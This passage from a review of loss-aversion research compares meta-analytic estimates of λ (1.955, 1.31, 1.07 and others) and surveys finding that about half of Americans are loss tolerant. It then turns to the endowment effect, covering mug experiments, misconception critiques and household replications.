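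The resulting collection of studies is very mixed. Just over half were laboratory experiments, and about half recruited students or other people from universities. Others used data on farmers, share prices, television game shows and, in one case, capuchin monkeys. Most rewards were money, but some were food, health or time.

The raw median of 1.69 and mean of 1.97 come from 522 estimates. Brown and colleagues left out 85 mean values of λ because the same paper also reported the median for the same group. Those 85 means averaged 3.47, while the corresponding medians averaged 1.71.

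This choice of summary also affects the pooled result. When Brown and colleagues ran their preferred model on each type of estimate separately, the average λ was 2.40 for means of participants' individual λs, 1.73 for medians of individual λs, and 1.84 for aggregate estimates, in which researchers fit a single λ to everyone's choices. The 1.73 is a better guide to the typical participant than the pooled 1.955, and using it would close about a third of the gap with Walasek, Mullett and Stewart's 1.31.

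The choice of statistical model has a smaller effect. Treating all the estimates as independent gives a mean of 1.81, but that assumption is hard to defend because a single paper supplied 53 of the estimates. The preferred model groups estimates by paper and allows for a long tail of high values, which raises the mean to 1.955. A version with a different assumption about outliers within papers gave 2.05.

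The 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102 covers only the uncertainty about the mean, so it is much narrower than the spread of results a new study might find. If papers vary as the preferred model assumes, 95% of them have a true average λ between about 0.9 and 3.8. About one paper in 20 would be below 1, and 18% below 1.31. A new experiment that found a λ of 1.3 would therefore be unremarkable, even though 1.3 is far outside the published interval.

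Brown and colleagues anticipate the objection that no single number can sum up such varied research. They reply that economists need a value for their models and sample-size calculations, and will pick one less carefully if nobody supplies it. That is a fair defence of calculating an average, but results vary so much from paper to paper that the researcher planning the teachers' bonuses would be unwise to base her sample size on 1.955 alone.

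### Which features of a study mattered

Brown and colleagues used a regression to estimate how λ differs with each recorded feature of a study, holding the other recorded features constant. λ was about 0.55 higher in field experiments than in laboratory experiments, 0.17 higher in samples of the general public than in university samples, and 0.06 lower with real money than with hypothetical money, but all three 95% intervals include zero. The clearest differences were between types of estimate, although λ was also 0.40 lower in studies from Oceania than in those from Europe. The recorded features together explained only 14.4% of the variation.

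Differences in design may still explain part of the unexplained variation. The recorded features include the participants, the reward, the curve and the method of questioning, but not the size of the stakes, the range of gains and losses or the order of the questions. Experiments have linked all three omitted features to how people respond to mixed gambles, but a regression cannot detect their effects if they were not recorded.

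Missing standard errors were a smaller problem. Of the 607 estimates, 192 came without one, including Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25. Brown and colleagues calculated 68 of the missing standard errors from other statistics and imputed plausible values for the other 124 based on λ, which explained 51% of the variation in the standard errors they had. Estimates without standard errors differed systematically from the rest, so dropping them could have distorted the average. But in the preferred model, leaving out the imputed cases changed the mean only from 1.955 to 1.962.

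### The lopsided funnel plot

If researchers or journals discard estimates near or below 1, the average of the remaining estimates will be too high. The usual check is a funnel plot, which graphs each estimate against its standard error. Precise estimates should fall close to the mean, and imprecise ones should scatter evenly on both sides. A shortage of low, imprecise estimates suggests that some studies were never published.

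In the plot for λ, many imprecise estimates lie far above the mean and hardly any lie far below it, while a large cluster of very precise estimates lies below the mean. Brown and colleagues consider a troubling explanation, that the true λ is about 0.8 to 1 and journals publish imprecise studies only when their estimates are higher. They think the asymmetry more likely comes from the mathematical properties of λ.

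The standard error of λ tends to grow with λ. If every study measures λ with an error of 20%, an estimate of 1 has a standard error of 0.2 and an estimate of 3 has a standard error of 0.6. Higher estimates will then look less precise, even if journals publish everything. This pattern also slightly lowers the pooled mean, because low estimates receive more weight.

Brown and colleagues support this explanation by pointing out that the precise low estimates appear only among papers that reported their own standard errors. Journals have no obvious reason to be biased only when choosing among those papers. But this argument is weaker than it seems. For 64 medians, the team approximated the standard error from the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Their printed formula multiplies that range by 1.35, but for a normal distribution it should divide by 1.35.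 If they used the formula as printed, these standard errors are about 1.8 times too large, which would make precise estimates scarcer in this group whichever explanation is right. The imputed standard errors cannot settle the question either, because the team predicted them from λ.

If the asymmetry is purely mechanical, taking logarithms should remove most of it, provided that the standard errors are converted too. Brown and colleagues report that plotting the logarithm of λ against precision did not change the pattern. This is some evidence against their explanation, unless they left the standard errors in their original units.

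Estimates in unpublished papers were 0.25 lower than those in published economics papers, with an interval from 0.67 lower to 0.15 higher. In an earlier version of the analysis, Brown and colleagues found a similar gap and argued that the resulting figure of about 1.7 could serve as a lower bound for the true mean. The true mean could be lower still, because people usually circulate a working paper in the hope of publishing it, so a study abandoned after finding no loss aversion would be missing from both groups. The team notes elsewhere that a study's result may affect whether anyone writes it up at all.

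Researchers' expectations could also influence what they report. At a conference in July 2019, Brown and colleagues offered a prize of 50 Canadian dollars for the best guesses of the mean and median λ in their collection. The median guesses among the 37 entries were 1.75 for the mean and 1.56 for the median, both below the true figures. People with those expectations would probably not have found a λ of 1.4 embarrassing, though they might still have thought a λ of 0.8 was a mistake.

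Publication bias has therefore probably raised the average, but there is no good evidence that it accounts for the whole gap between 1 and 1.955. It also cannot explain a difference between two types of published study, which the other meta-analyses examine.

### Refitting the raw choices

Walasek, Mullett and Stewart recalculated λ from the participants' choices instead of pooling the coefficients that other researchers had reported. According to Brown and colleagues, the analysis covered published experiments that used mixed gambles and had raw data available. It excluded experiments that adapted each question to the participant's previous answers, because these could have interfered with the estimation. The remaining 17 articles supplied 19 estimates.

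The team fitted the same version of prospect theory to every dataset, with a single exponent for gains and losses. The mean λ was 1.31, and the lower end of its confidence interval was 1.1. Only six of the 19 individual estimates showed significant loss aversion. The estimates still differed a great deal between studies, even with the same model.

Using a common model at least solves the problem of units. In the larger collection, 112 estimates came from models with separate exponents for gains and losses, which make λ depend on the currency unit. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 sets of estimates from 166 papers, covering every part of prospect theory except λ, and its averages correspond to exponents of 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses. With these exponents, the person who was indifferent between refusing a coin flip and playing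 it to win $6 or lose $4.50 has a λ of 1.14 when the amounts are measured in dollars but 0.95 when they are measured in cents.

Such distortions can raise or lower an estimate, so they may largely cancel out in an average. Brown and colleagues found that estimates with separate exponents were only 0.10 lower than those with a common one, and the interval for that difference easily included zero. The unit problem therefore better explains why the estimates vary than why their mean is as high as it is.

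The method of questioning may matter more. Imai and colleagues found that it was the best single predictor of the other prospect theory parameters. When participants worked through a list of choices, rather than making separate choices between two options, their curves were straighter and they were less sensitive to differences in probability. When they had to name an amount themselves, they gave less weight to gambles' better outcomes for gains. These differences affect λ, because a straighter curve gives a higher λ for the same willingness to bet.

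Imai and colleagues warn that their results don't prove cause and effect, because studies that use different methods also differ in other ways. They recommend experiments that change only the method. The evidence on λ itself is even weaker. In Brown and colleagues' regression, λ was 0.44 higher when people named a matching amount than when they made separate choices, but the interval ran from 0.86 lower to 1.49 higher, which is compatible with a very large effect or none.

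It is therefore unclear how much of the drop to 1.31 comes from the common model and how much from the choice of 17 articles. Comparing the λ originally reported in each article with the refitted one would help to separate the two effects. If the original values also averaged about 1.3, the selection of studies would be responsible for the drop, whereas an average of nearly 2 would mean that the model was responsible.

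Refitting the raw data with a consistent model also cannot correct for why participants refused bets. If they refused because of the amounts on offer or a reluctance to gamble, the estimates of λ will be consistent but may still be wrong.

Busch (2024) used raw choices to test whether people weigh losses differently when they learn the payoffs from experience. Participants in most experiments read the amounts and probabilities, but in experience tasks they sample each option repeatedly to see what it pays before choosing. Busch estimated λ for both kinds of task across several datasets and found that losses generally weighed more than gains in both. The gap between the tasks was small (0.14 standard deviations) and too uncertain to establish a real difference. Busch's later work suggests that loss aversion may be somewhat stronger in choices from experience, so the question remains open.

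### Loss aversion among shoppers

Neumann and Böckenholt's 2014 meta-analysis pooled 109 estimates from 33 studies of a different kind of decision, how consumers choose between brands. Brown and colleagues report its mean λ as 1.49 in a basic model and 1.73 in one that accounted for differences between studies.

In this research, a loss is usually a price above what the shopper treats as normal, and a gain is a price below it. λ compares how strongly the two affect purchases. If a price 10 cents above normal reduces a brand's appeal 1.5 times as much as a price 10 cents below normal increases it, λ is 1.5. Nobody is offered a bet, so a reluctance to gamble cannot inflate λ.

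Estimates from shopping data may overstate loss aversion because some shoppers care much more about prices than others. Bargain hunters may get used to low prices, so an ordinary price looks like a loss to them, while less price-conscious shoppers see it as normal or even as a gain. In a model that treats all shoppers alike, bargain hunters' strong reaction to any price may look like a strong reaction to losses. In the meta-analysis, models that allowed for differences between shoppers gave lower values of λ, which is consistent with this concern.

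Estimates were also lower when the reference point was external, such as the other prices on the shelf, than when it was internal, such as a remembered price. As in the larger collection, unpublished studies found less loss aversion than published ones. But here the recorded features explained nearly all the variation, perhaps because studies of brand choice are much more alike.

Neumann and Böckenholt's two averages are not directly comparable with 1.955 because they pooled the logarithms of λ, which reduces the influence of very high values. The closest equivalent in the larger collection is the middle of the fitted distribution of papers, about 1.83. This is close to 1.73, but the similarity may be a coincidence, since 1.83 comes mostly from gambles and 1.73 comes from groceries and similar purchases.

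### Where the 1.07 comes from

Yechiam and Zeif reanalyzed the 607 estimates using features that the original team had not recorded. According to *Mimicry without understanding*, they found that λ was only 1.07, and not significantly above 1, in tasks where gains and losses were equal in size and the questions did not come in a fixed progression.

There are good reasons for both conditions. Walasek and Stewart had found that whether people accept a bet depends partly on the range of the other bets they are offered, and Zeif and Yechiam's experiments had found that a list of steadily increasing losses can make people more cautious. Neither condition depends on the λ that a study reported. The experiments also came out before the re-analysis, so the team was testing an existing idea and not just searching 150 papers for a low estimate.

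Yet the studies with equal gains and losses are not a random sample of the collection. They may also have smaller stakes, different participants or a different method of questioning, any of which could lower λ. If a few laboratories ran most of them, the 1.07 would partly reflect how those laboratories usually run experiments. Only an experiment that randomly assigns people to different designs can isolate the effect of the design.

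Equal ranges also make strong loss aversion harder to measure. Suppose gains and losses both run from $6 to $20, and people value money in proportion to its amount. Anyone with a λ above 3.33 will refuse every bet, because even the best one offers $20 against $6. If the gains run from $12 to $40 and the losses stay the same, only people with a λ above 6.67 will refuse every bet. Researchers often drop these participants or cap their λ. Either choice lowers the mean, and it affects more people when the ranges are equal. Capping affects the median much less, though dropping these participants would lower it too.

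A result that is not significantly above 1 is also compatible with some loss aversion. The confidence interval around Walasek, Mullett and Stewart's mean of 1.31 extends 0.21 below it. If the interval around 1.07 extends as far above, the true value could be as high as 1.28. This is near the bottom of the 1.25 to 1.45 range that Bleichrodt and L'Haridon found with a method that avoids lists of fixed bets. Zhao and colleagues, who used equal ranges and allowed for a bias towards refusing, still found 1.5.

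The subset was therefore a reasonable choice for showing that 1.955 depends on how researchers set up their questions, but it is less convincing as an estimate of λ for people in general. It also reuses part of the same collection, which probably includes some of the 17 refitted articles too. Treating the meta-analyses as independent evidence for or against loss aversion would count some experiments two or three times.

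### The estimates side by side

The table includes 95% intervals in brackets where they apply to the figure shown.

| Analysis | Estimates pooled | Mean λ | What it is an average of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, all estimates | 607 from 150 papers | 1.955 (1.820–2.102) | Papers' average coefficients, across many designs, definitions and populations |
| Brown and colleagues, individual means | 160 | 2.40 (2.13–2.71) | Group means, which a few very cautious people can raise |
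| Brown and colleagues, aggregate estimates | 281 | 1.84 (1.65–2.08) | Single coefficients fitted to a whole group's choices |
| Brown and colleagues, individual medians | 166 | 1.73 (1.57–1.90) | The middle participant in each group |
| Neumann and Böckenholt | 109 from 33 studies | 1.49 basic, 1.73 adjusted | Shoppers' reactions to losses and gains in brand choice, averaged as logarithms |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart | 19 from 17 articles | 1.31 (lower limit 1.1) | Coefficients refitted with one model to raw choices about mixed gambles |
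| Yechiam and Zeif | A subset of the 607 | 1.07 (not significantly above 1) | Coefficients from tasks with equal gains and losses in no fixed order |

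## How many people are loss averse

A group can have a mean λ well above 1 even if most of its members are not loss averse. Suppose ten people have λ values of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.5, 2.5, 4 and 7. The mean is 1.89, close to the pooled mean of 1.955, but six of the ten are loss tolerant. If they value money linearly, those six would accept a coin flip to win $10 or lose $11. In a second group of ten, everyone might have a λ of 1.89 and refuse the same flip. A researcher who had only the means could not tell the two groups apart. A median is more informative, but a group with a median of 1.7 could still have almost half its members below 1.

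### Three paid surveys of Americans

Chapman and colleagues measured λ separately for each person. They surveyed 2,000 American adults in spring 2015, surveyed them again about six months later, and surveyed another 1,000 in February and March 2020. The polling company YouGov built both samples to represent the adult population, including people with little education, whom laboratories and research websites tend to miss. Participants earned points worth about a tenth of a cent each, and their choices in one randomly selected part of the survey affected their pay. Average pay in 2020 was $10.

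The team chose the questions with an adaptive method called DOSE (dynamically optimized sequential experimentation). DOSE starts by treating every λ from 0.1 to 4.5 as equally likely, which makes its first estimate 2.3. After each answer, it updates those probabilities and picks the next question that should narrow down λ the most.

A simplified case shows how the updating works. Suppose a person's λ can only be 0.5 or 2, with equal probability, and the person values money linearly. A coin flip to win $10 or lose $8 then has a value of:

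V = 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × λ × 8

V is 3 if λ is 0.5 and −3 if λ is 2. The chance of accepting is 1 / (1 + e^(−μV)), where μ measures how consistently the person chooses. When μ is 0.5, someone whose λ is 0.5 accepts 82% of the time and someone whose λ is 2 accepts 18% of the time. If the person accepts, the probability that λ is 0.5 rises from 50% to 82%. If that answer was careless, later answers can still reverse the estimate.

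The 2020 participants answered one set of 20 questions and another of ten. At the start of the longer set they received $15 in points, and any losses would come out of that money. All the gambles were coin flips. Some involved only gains or only losses, which let the team separate λ from the curvature of the value function.

Everyone got the same fourth question, the coin flip to win $10 or lose $12 that 60% of the public accepted. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues explain in *Online Appendix for “Looming Large or Seeming Small?”* that no earlier question in the set had a possible loss. The range of the other bets therefore could not have influenced the answers.

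### Around half were loss tolerant

The table gives the percentage of people whose estimated λ is below 1. Chapman and colleagues also gave similar surveys to 369 University of Pittsburgh students in 2019 and 437 in 2021. The last two rows come from traditional lists of choices, which the 2020 and 2021 participants also completed.

| Method | US public | Students |
|---|---|---|
| 20 adaptive questions (public 2020, students 2021) | 57% | 32% |
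| 10 adaptive questions (public 2020, students 2021) | 47% | 22% |
| 10 adaptive questions (public 2015, students 2019) | 55% | 16% |
| List that varied the possible loss | 54% | 35% |
| List that varied a sure alternative to the gamble | 42% | 23% |

The 57% and 47% figures come from the same 1,000 people, so the ten-percentage-point difference is due entirely to the choice of questions. Chapman and colleagues attribute the difference partly to DOSE's starting estimate of 2.3, because ten answers are less able than 20 to bring an estimate below 1. The data don't support a much more precise figure than "around half".

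The same result appears in people's choices, without relying on the fitted coefficients. In the longer set, 64% of the public accepted at least one coin flip in which the possible loss exceeded the possible gain, compared with 35% of students. Nearly 40% of the public accepted at least one in which the loss was more than double the gain. In one of the traditional lists, 22% preferred an even chance of winning $4 or losing $10 to nothing.

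Economists did not expect this result. Before publishing, the team asked 87 experts to predict how many people would accept the coin flip to win $10 or lose $12. On average, they predicted 31% for students, close to the actual 28%, but 30% for the public, which was half the actual figure. Only 10% of the experts said they would take the bet themselves, so their own intuitions may have misled them about other people.

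Chapman and colleagues say that earlier research, mostly with students or in laboratories, classified 70% to 90% of participants as loss averse. In the 11 studies they averaged, 33% of participants were loss tolerant, so at most 67% were loss averse, slightly below that range. The type of participant probably explains much of the contrast. Among the 138 college-educated people under 35 in the 2020 sample, 31% were loss tolerant, almost the same share as among the Pittsburgh students.

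The choice of questions may also explain some of the difference between studies. In 2011, von Gaudecker and colleagues published a median λ of 2.38 for a general population, but none of their 56 gambles lost money on average, so loss-tolerant people had no chance to reveal their tolerance. In 2023, Delavande and colleagues found that 43% of another representative sample were loss tolerant.

### Was it the researchers' money?

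Mrkva and colleagues' result from American households is the hardest to reconcile with these surveys. Almost none of those households would accept an even bet, yet most of Chapman and colleagues' sample took a losing bet, which is a worse offer. Both teams sampled the whole country, so the type of participant cannot explain the difference.

One obvious difference is that the households imagined losing their own money, while the YouGov participants could lose only points they had just received. People may gamble more freely with a windfall (the house money effect). Chapman and colleagues doubt that this mattered. They tested a model in which participants counted the $15 as part of every payoff, so that even a "loss" left them with a gain. This model correctly predicted 59% of choices in the longer set, compared with 74% for the standard model.

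That test rules out only the most extreme version of the effect. People could recognize a loss as a loss and still mind it less because they had only just received the money. Zeif and Yechiam's participants may have done so, since they accepted an even $6 bet more often with money they had just been given than with hypothetical money. But the Pittsburgh students also received the $15, and most of them refused the losing bet. An earlier experiment by Etchart-Vincent and l'Haridon found similar behaviour whether people lost money from an endowment or their own money. House money may have raised loss tolerance overall, but it does not readily explain why the public was so much more loss tolerant than the students.

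### Checks for noise and inattention

If everyone had answered at random, 50% would have accepted the losing bet, so carelessness in this long online survey (the median length was 42 minutes) cannot explain the 60% acceptance rate. Among the third of participants who scored lowest on a test of reasoning, the rate was around 70%.

Chapman and colleagues also looked for signs of inattention:

- 90% of participants passed all three attention checks, and 53% of that group were loss tolerant.
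- Leaving out the faster half of participants gave 58%.
- When the 20 questions came early in the survey, 62% were loss tolerant, compared with 53% when they came late, so tiredness did not create the result.
- Only 2% picked the gamble every time or the sure amount every time.

The estimated share of loss-tolerant people also depends on other assumptions about the value function. Allowing separate curvature for gains and losses raised it from 57% to 68%. Changing the reference point, for example to the average payoff of the gamble, gave estimates from 41% to 73%. Even the lowest of these estimates is above the 33% average from earlier studies.

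Chapman and colleagues also checked whether YouGov's payment system affected people's choices. Members can exchange points only when they reach certain totals, so someone just above a total might refuse a bet to avoid dropping below it, while someone with points to spare might not care about losing a few. People who risked dropping below a total accepted the losing bet about as often as everyone else (59% compared with 60%).

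The repeat survey is the best evidence that λ reflects something lasting about a person. Estimates of λ from the two surveys correlated at 0.38, close to the 0.41 for risk aversion. Of the people whom DOSE first classified as loss tolerant, 71% were loss tolerant again about six months later, compared with the roughly 54% expected if the two results were unrelated. But around three in ten people in each category switched to the other, so researchers should not treat the label as fixed for any one participant.

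### Gambling, shares and financial shocks

If λ measures a real preference, it should predict behavior outside the survey. Loss-tolerant people had gambled more recently, both on lottery tickets and scratch cards and on more serious forms such as casinos and sports betting. Risk aversion, measured separately, predicted neither kind of gambling. This suggests that λ measures something distinct from general caution.

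Loss-tolerant people also held more of their financial assets in stocks, but in the whole sample the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The pattern was clearer among people with at least $50,000 in financial assets. In that group, a λ one standard deviation higher was associated with holding 4.7 percentage points less of those assets in stocks.

Loss-tolerant people were also more likely to report a recent financial shock: a drop in income, a major car or home repair, or another large unexpected bill. They had fewer financial assets, even after adjustment for income and education. λ was unrelated to personal shocks such as divorce.

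These links are weak. The correlations with gambling and financial shocks were between −0.12 and −0.13, so λ explains less than 2% of the variation in each. The direction of cause is also unclear, because people who don't mind losses may take risks that cost them money, or people who often lose money may get used to it. Some shocks, such as a car breaking down, are not obviously caused by taking bad bets, so at least some of the link with shocks probably arises because hardship makes people more tolerant of losses or because a third factor affects both. Chapman and colleagues suggest that loss tolerance may be a harmful bias, but acknowledge that their data cannot establish cause and effect.

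### Does ability raise or lower loss aversion?

Cognitive ability was the strongest predictor of λ that Chapman and colleagues examined. They measured it with six questions from an intelligence test and three arithmetic problems that each had a tempting wrong answer. Higher scorers were more loss averse (a correlation of 0.20) but less risk averse when only gains were at stake (−0.30). The lowest-scoring third accepted 60% of the coin flips that lost money on average, compared with 35% for the highest-scoring third.

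Better arithmetic alone does not explain the high scorers' choices, because they accepted only 65% of the favourable flips, against 74% for the lowest-scoring third. Someone who always chose the option with the higher average payoff would have accepted all of them. High scorers departed from that rule by being too cautious about losses, and low scorers by not being cautious enough.

More educated people were also more loss averse in this survey, with a correlation of 0.16. This conflicts with Mrkva and colleagues' finding that more educated Americans were less loss averse. Their results on car buyers' knowledge are easier to reconcile with the survey, because knowing a lot about one feature of a car is different from scoring well on reasoning puzzles.

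The conflicting results on education may come partly from how the teams calculated λ. Mrkva and colleagues used only refused bets, so their λ also includes ordinary risk aversion. When they adjusted for a question about risky savings, the link with education shrank from −0.17 to −0.10. Chapman and colleagues measured loss aversion and risk aversion separately, and found that less able people were more risk averse over gains.

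But the disagreement remains in the raw answers, which don't depend on a model. In the 2020 survey, more educated people were also more likely to refuse two losing bets that everyone was offered. Mrkva and colleagues found the link with education even among millionaires, so the disagreement is not just because less educated households could not afford a $100 loss. The studies also differ in whether the money was real or hypothetical and whether the questions were fixed or adaptive, but nobody has yet given both tasks to the same people. Among other studies, Stango and Zinman found that Americans with higher cognitive ability were more loss averse, while Andersson and colleagues found no relationship in Denmark. This evidence does not justify assuming that a more educated sample will be either more or less loss averse.

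### Students around the world

l’Haridon and Vieider (2019), in *All over the map*, compared 2,939 students in 30 countries. The students made real choices, with losses coming out of money the researchers provided, and the team adjusted the amounts for local prices. The overall λ was 1.94. The estimated distribution had a median of 2, with 94% of coefficients between 1 and 5. At most 6% of these students were therefore loss tolerant, far fewer than at Pittsburgh.

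That 6% is less reliable than the median. Each student priced 28 gambles, but only one was mixed, so the team had only one answer per person for estimating λ. They also assumed that the logarithm of λ follows a bell curve, which partly determines the estimated share of people below 1. DOSE used several mixed questions and did not assume a shape for the distribution of λ across people.

Students in poorer countries had a higher λ. The team estimated that λ would be about 0.45 higher in a country with a tenth of the United States' income per person. Yet these students were more willing to take risks when a gamble offered only gains or only losses, so they were not more cautious in general. Within countries, students with better grades had a slightly lower λ, the opposite of Chapman and colleagues' result for ability. Differences between countries accounted for only about 30% of the variation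 in λ, so most of the variation was within countries.

Culture is another possible explanation. *The Impact of Culture on Loss Aversion* (Wang, Rieger and Hens, 2020) surveyed people in 53 countries using hypothetical lotteries and Geert Hofstede's scales of national culture. Loss aversion was higher in countries that scored higher on individualism, acceptance of social hierarchy and "masculinity", Hofstede's term for valuing competition and achievement. L’Haridon and Vieider found that the same scales explained almost nothing in their own data.

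Xie, Hwang and Pantelous, in *Loss aversion around the world*, inferred λ from how pension funds in 31 OECD countries divided their investments. Their estimates were similar to those of Wang, Rieger and Hens, but only individualism was related to loss aversion. They also found that loss aversion increased with wealth, whereas l'Haridon and Vieider found more of it in poorer countries. Fund managers invest other people's savings under national regulations, so their decisions may be weak evidence of how a typical citizen weighs a loss. In all three studies, average loss aversion was common across countries, but the results differed on which countries had the most.

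### Age

Chapman and colleagues did not confirm Mrkva and colleagues' finding that older people are more loss averse. In their data, λ had no clear relationship with age in the 20-question set and was slightly lower among older people in the ten-question sets.

Pooling studies has not settled how age affects loss aversion. *A Meta-analysis of Age-related effect on Loss Aversion* (Gupta and Mukherjee, 2025) combined seven studies and found a small positive effect of age, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.17. The result depended on how researchers had recorded age. In five studies that used age in years (1,103 people), the coefficient was −0.005. If that is the change in λ per year, λ would fall by about 0.2 between the ages of 25 and 65. In studies that sorted people into age groups (1,856 people), the effect was close to zero. With so few studies, one or two unusual samples could determine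 whether the average effect is positive or negative.

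## The endowment effect and the preference for the status quo

Much of loss aversion's fame comes from the endowment effect, a finding that involves no gambling. People ask more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. This gap between selling and buying prices can replicate even if loss aversion doesn't cause it, and most of the dispute is about the cause.

### Mugs, pens and chocolate

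*Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) reports the best-known experiments. In the first, 44 students at Cornell University began by trading tokens that the researchers would redeem for a stated sum. The researchers then gave every second student a Cornell coffee mug, which cost $6 at the bookstore. On a form listing possible prices, owners marked whether they would sell at each price, and the other students marked whether they would buy a mug with their own money.

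The mugs were assigned at random, so the students who liked them most were as likely to be without one as to have one. About half of the 22 mugs should therefore have changed hands. Instead, the students made four trades in the first round, one in the second and two in each of the last two. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered $2.75 in the first round and $2.25 after that. The tokens had traded almost exactly as economic theory predicts, so the students evidently understood the forms.

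In a later experiment, 59 students knew that a random draw would set the price, so nobody could gain by misstating a value. Owners still asked for a median of $5.75 and buyers offered $2.25. Franciosi et al. (1996) noted that the groups still differed in wealth, because the owners had a mug and the buyers did not.

Kahneman and colleagues dealt with this by adding choosers, who did not own a mug and picked either a mug or cash at each price. Sellers and choosers had the same options, because both would go home with a mug or with money. The median prices were:

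| Participants | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 students at Simon Fraser University | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| 117 students at the University of British Columbia | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

The effect also appears without money. In an experiment that Jack Knetsch published in 1989, one class received mugs, another received bars of Swiss chocolate, and students in both could trade one for the other. In a third class that chose freely, 56% took the mug. But 89% of the mug owners kept their mugs, and only 10% of the chocolate owners traded their chocolate for a mug.

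### From a price gap to λ

Kahneman and colleagues explained the gap by loss aversion. A seller counts the mug as a loss and a chooser counts it as a gain, so the seller wants more money for it. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, set out the reasoning in equations. Suppose a mug is worth G dollars to someone who is simply gaining it, money has value in proportion to its amount, and λ multiplies losses of mugs and money alike. Then:

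lowest selling price = λ × G

highest buying price = G / λ

selling price / buying price = λ²

The Cornell prices of $5.25 and $2.25 have a ratio of 2.33. If buyers experience ordinary spending as a loss, λ is the square root of that ratio, or about 1.53. Other researchers treat the ratio itself as λ, which amounts to assuming that buyers don't. The mug prices therefore give a λ close to the well-known estimate of 2.25 only if ordinary spending doesn't feel like a loss.

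The choosers' prices let us estimate λ separately for mugs and for money. At Simon Fraser, dividing the sellers' median by the choosers' gives a λ of 2.28 for mugs, and dividing the choosers' median by the buyers' gives 1.09 for money. At British Columbia, the figures are 2.00 and 1.75. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people are reluctant to sell but hardly reluctant to buy, which fits the Simon Fraser figures much better than the British Columbia ones.

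All these calculations assume that sellers differ from choosers only in counting the mug as a loss. If sellers ask for more out of habit, confusion or indifference, the same division still produces a number above 1, but it does not measure loss aversion.

### Do people misunderstand the question?

Sellers often gain by asking for more than an object is worth to them, but not in an experiment that draws the price at random. If an owner values a mug at $4 but asks for $6, and the price drawn is $5, she keeps a mug worth $4 to her instead of getting $5. People new to this procedure may not realize that asking for too much can leave them worse off.

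In *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap* (2005), Plott and Zeiler tested whether participants' misconceptions about the experiment could account for the endowment effect. They kept decisions anonymous, explained how the random price worked, and gave participants practice with real money before they priced a mug. The gap for mugs disappeared. In *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* (2010), they concluded that experimenters can make the gap appear or disappear by changing the procedure.

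Participants in Plott and Zeiler's (2005) experiment priced 14 lotteries as practice before they priced a mug. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) pointed out that the unpublished lottery data showed a persistent gap between buying and selling prices. They repeated the procedure with new participants and again found no gap for mugs and a clear gap for lotteries. Plott and Zeiler replied that the lottery rounds were the training, so participants were still untrained when they began them. They also found irrational prices in the lottery data, and signs that buyers and sellers formed different beliefs about the odds. They conceded that two sentences in their 2005 abstract could mislead readers if taken out of context.

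Their defence is reasonable, since they had only set out to explain mug prices, but it means they need one explanation for mugs and another for lotteries. Their procedure also changed several things at once, so we cannot tell which change removed the gap. Isoni and colleagues suggested that the instructions and the placement of the mug may have made owners less likely to think of selling as a loss. If so, the procedure removed loss aversion itself rather than a misunderstanding.

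Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, reported a failed replication of the mug result. Chapman and colleagues trained their participants extensively in how to fill in price lists and checked their understanding, and still found a gap for lottery tickets. Misunderstanding probably inflates the endowment effect in some experiments, but it doesn't convincingly explain all of it.

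### Experienced traders and ordinary households

Kahneman and colleagues had repeated their markets four or five times without the gap closing, but an hour in a classroom gives people little trading experience. In 2003, the economist John List published a study of people who trade regularly, including collectors and dealers at sports-card shows. Inexperienced traders tended to keep whatever they were given, but those with more experience traded about as often as standard theory predicts. List also tested whether this difference arose only because people who part easily with their possessions become traders, and concluded that experience itself played a significant role.

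This limits the endowment effect, but it is less damaging to the loss aversion account than it may look. Kahneman and colleagues had already said that they expected no effect for goods held for resale, and a dealer's cards are such goods. Experience does not always remove the effect, however. *The Endowment Effect in the General Population* (Fehr and Kübler, 2022) cites evidence from India that even experienced investors were reluctant to trade shares they had received through a lottery, although shares are a very clear case of goods held for resale.

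Fehr and Kübler's study is the best recent test of Knetsch's swap experiment. They preregistered it and ran it within a long-running survey of German households, which gives participants a small gift. Interviewers gave each household either a microfibre towel or a notebook with a pen, both worth about €5, and offered a swap at the end of the interview. In a separate group that chose freely, 58% took the notebook.

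Only about a third of the 2,807 people who could swap did. Receiving the notebook first raised the share who ended up with it by roughly 35 percentage points. The equivalent difference for the mug in Knetsch's classrooms was 79 points. The effect replicated in a far broader sample but was less than half as large, though the objects and setting also differed.

Half of these households knew from the start that they would be able to swap. In a theory by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, the reference point is what people expect to have, so advance notice should have made these households more willing to trade. But about the same share swapped with notice (32.4%) as without it (32.7%). Most people apparently regarded the gift as theirs straight away.

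Smaller replications point the same way:

- Kurt, Livingston and Young (2025), in *Using Bayes Factor Functions to synthesize evidence from replications of experiments*, are repeating the 1990 mug experiment in a series of university classes. After the first five classes, their best estimate of the effect was about 0.61 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.
- Ziano and colleagues repeated three experiments on how ownership affects liking and value in 2020. For one of them, FORRT's *Beyond mere ownership* records the outcome as "mixed", although the replication team called it a success.
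- Transparent Replications, a project that repeats recent psychology studies, confirmed an endowment effect for information with no practical use. The effect remained after the team controlled for the order of the questions.

### Sticking with what is already there

The endowment effect is closely related to status quo bias, the tendency to stay with an existing option. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated this bias in 1988 with hypothetical decisions. Real choices can be even more lopsided. In the early 1990s, drivers in Pennsylvania had a full right to sue after an accident unless they gave it up for cheaper insurance, and 75% kept it. Drivers in New Jersey had to pay extra for the same right, and only 20% bought it.

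In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the 1988 scenarios in two preregistered studies, with 311 and 316 Americans on Mechanical Turk. In one scenario, a safety commission divides its budget between cars and highways. Some participants saw four possible divisions with no further information, while others also learned that one of the four was the commission's present budget.

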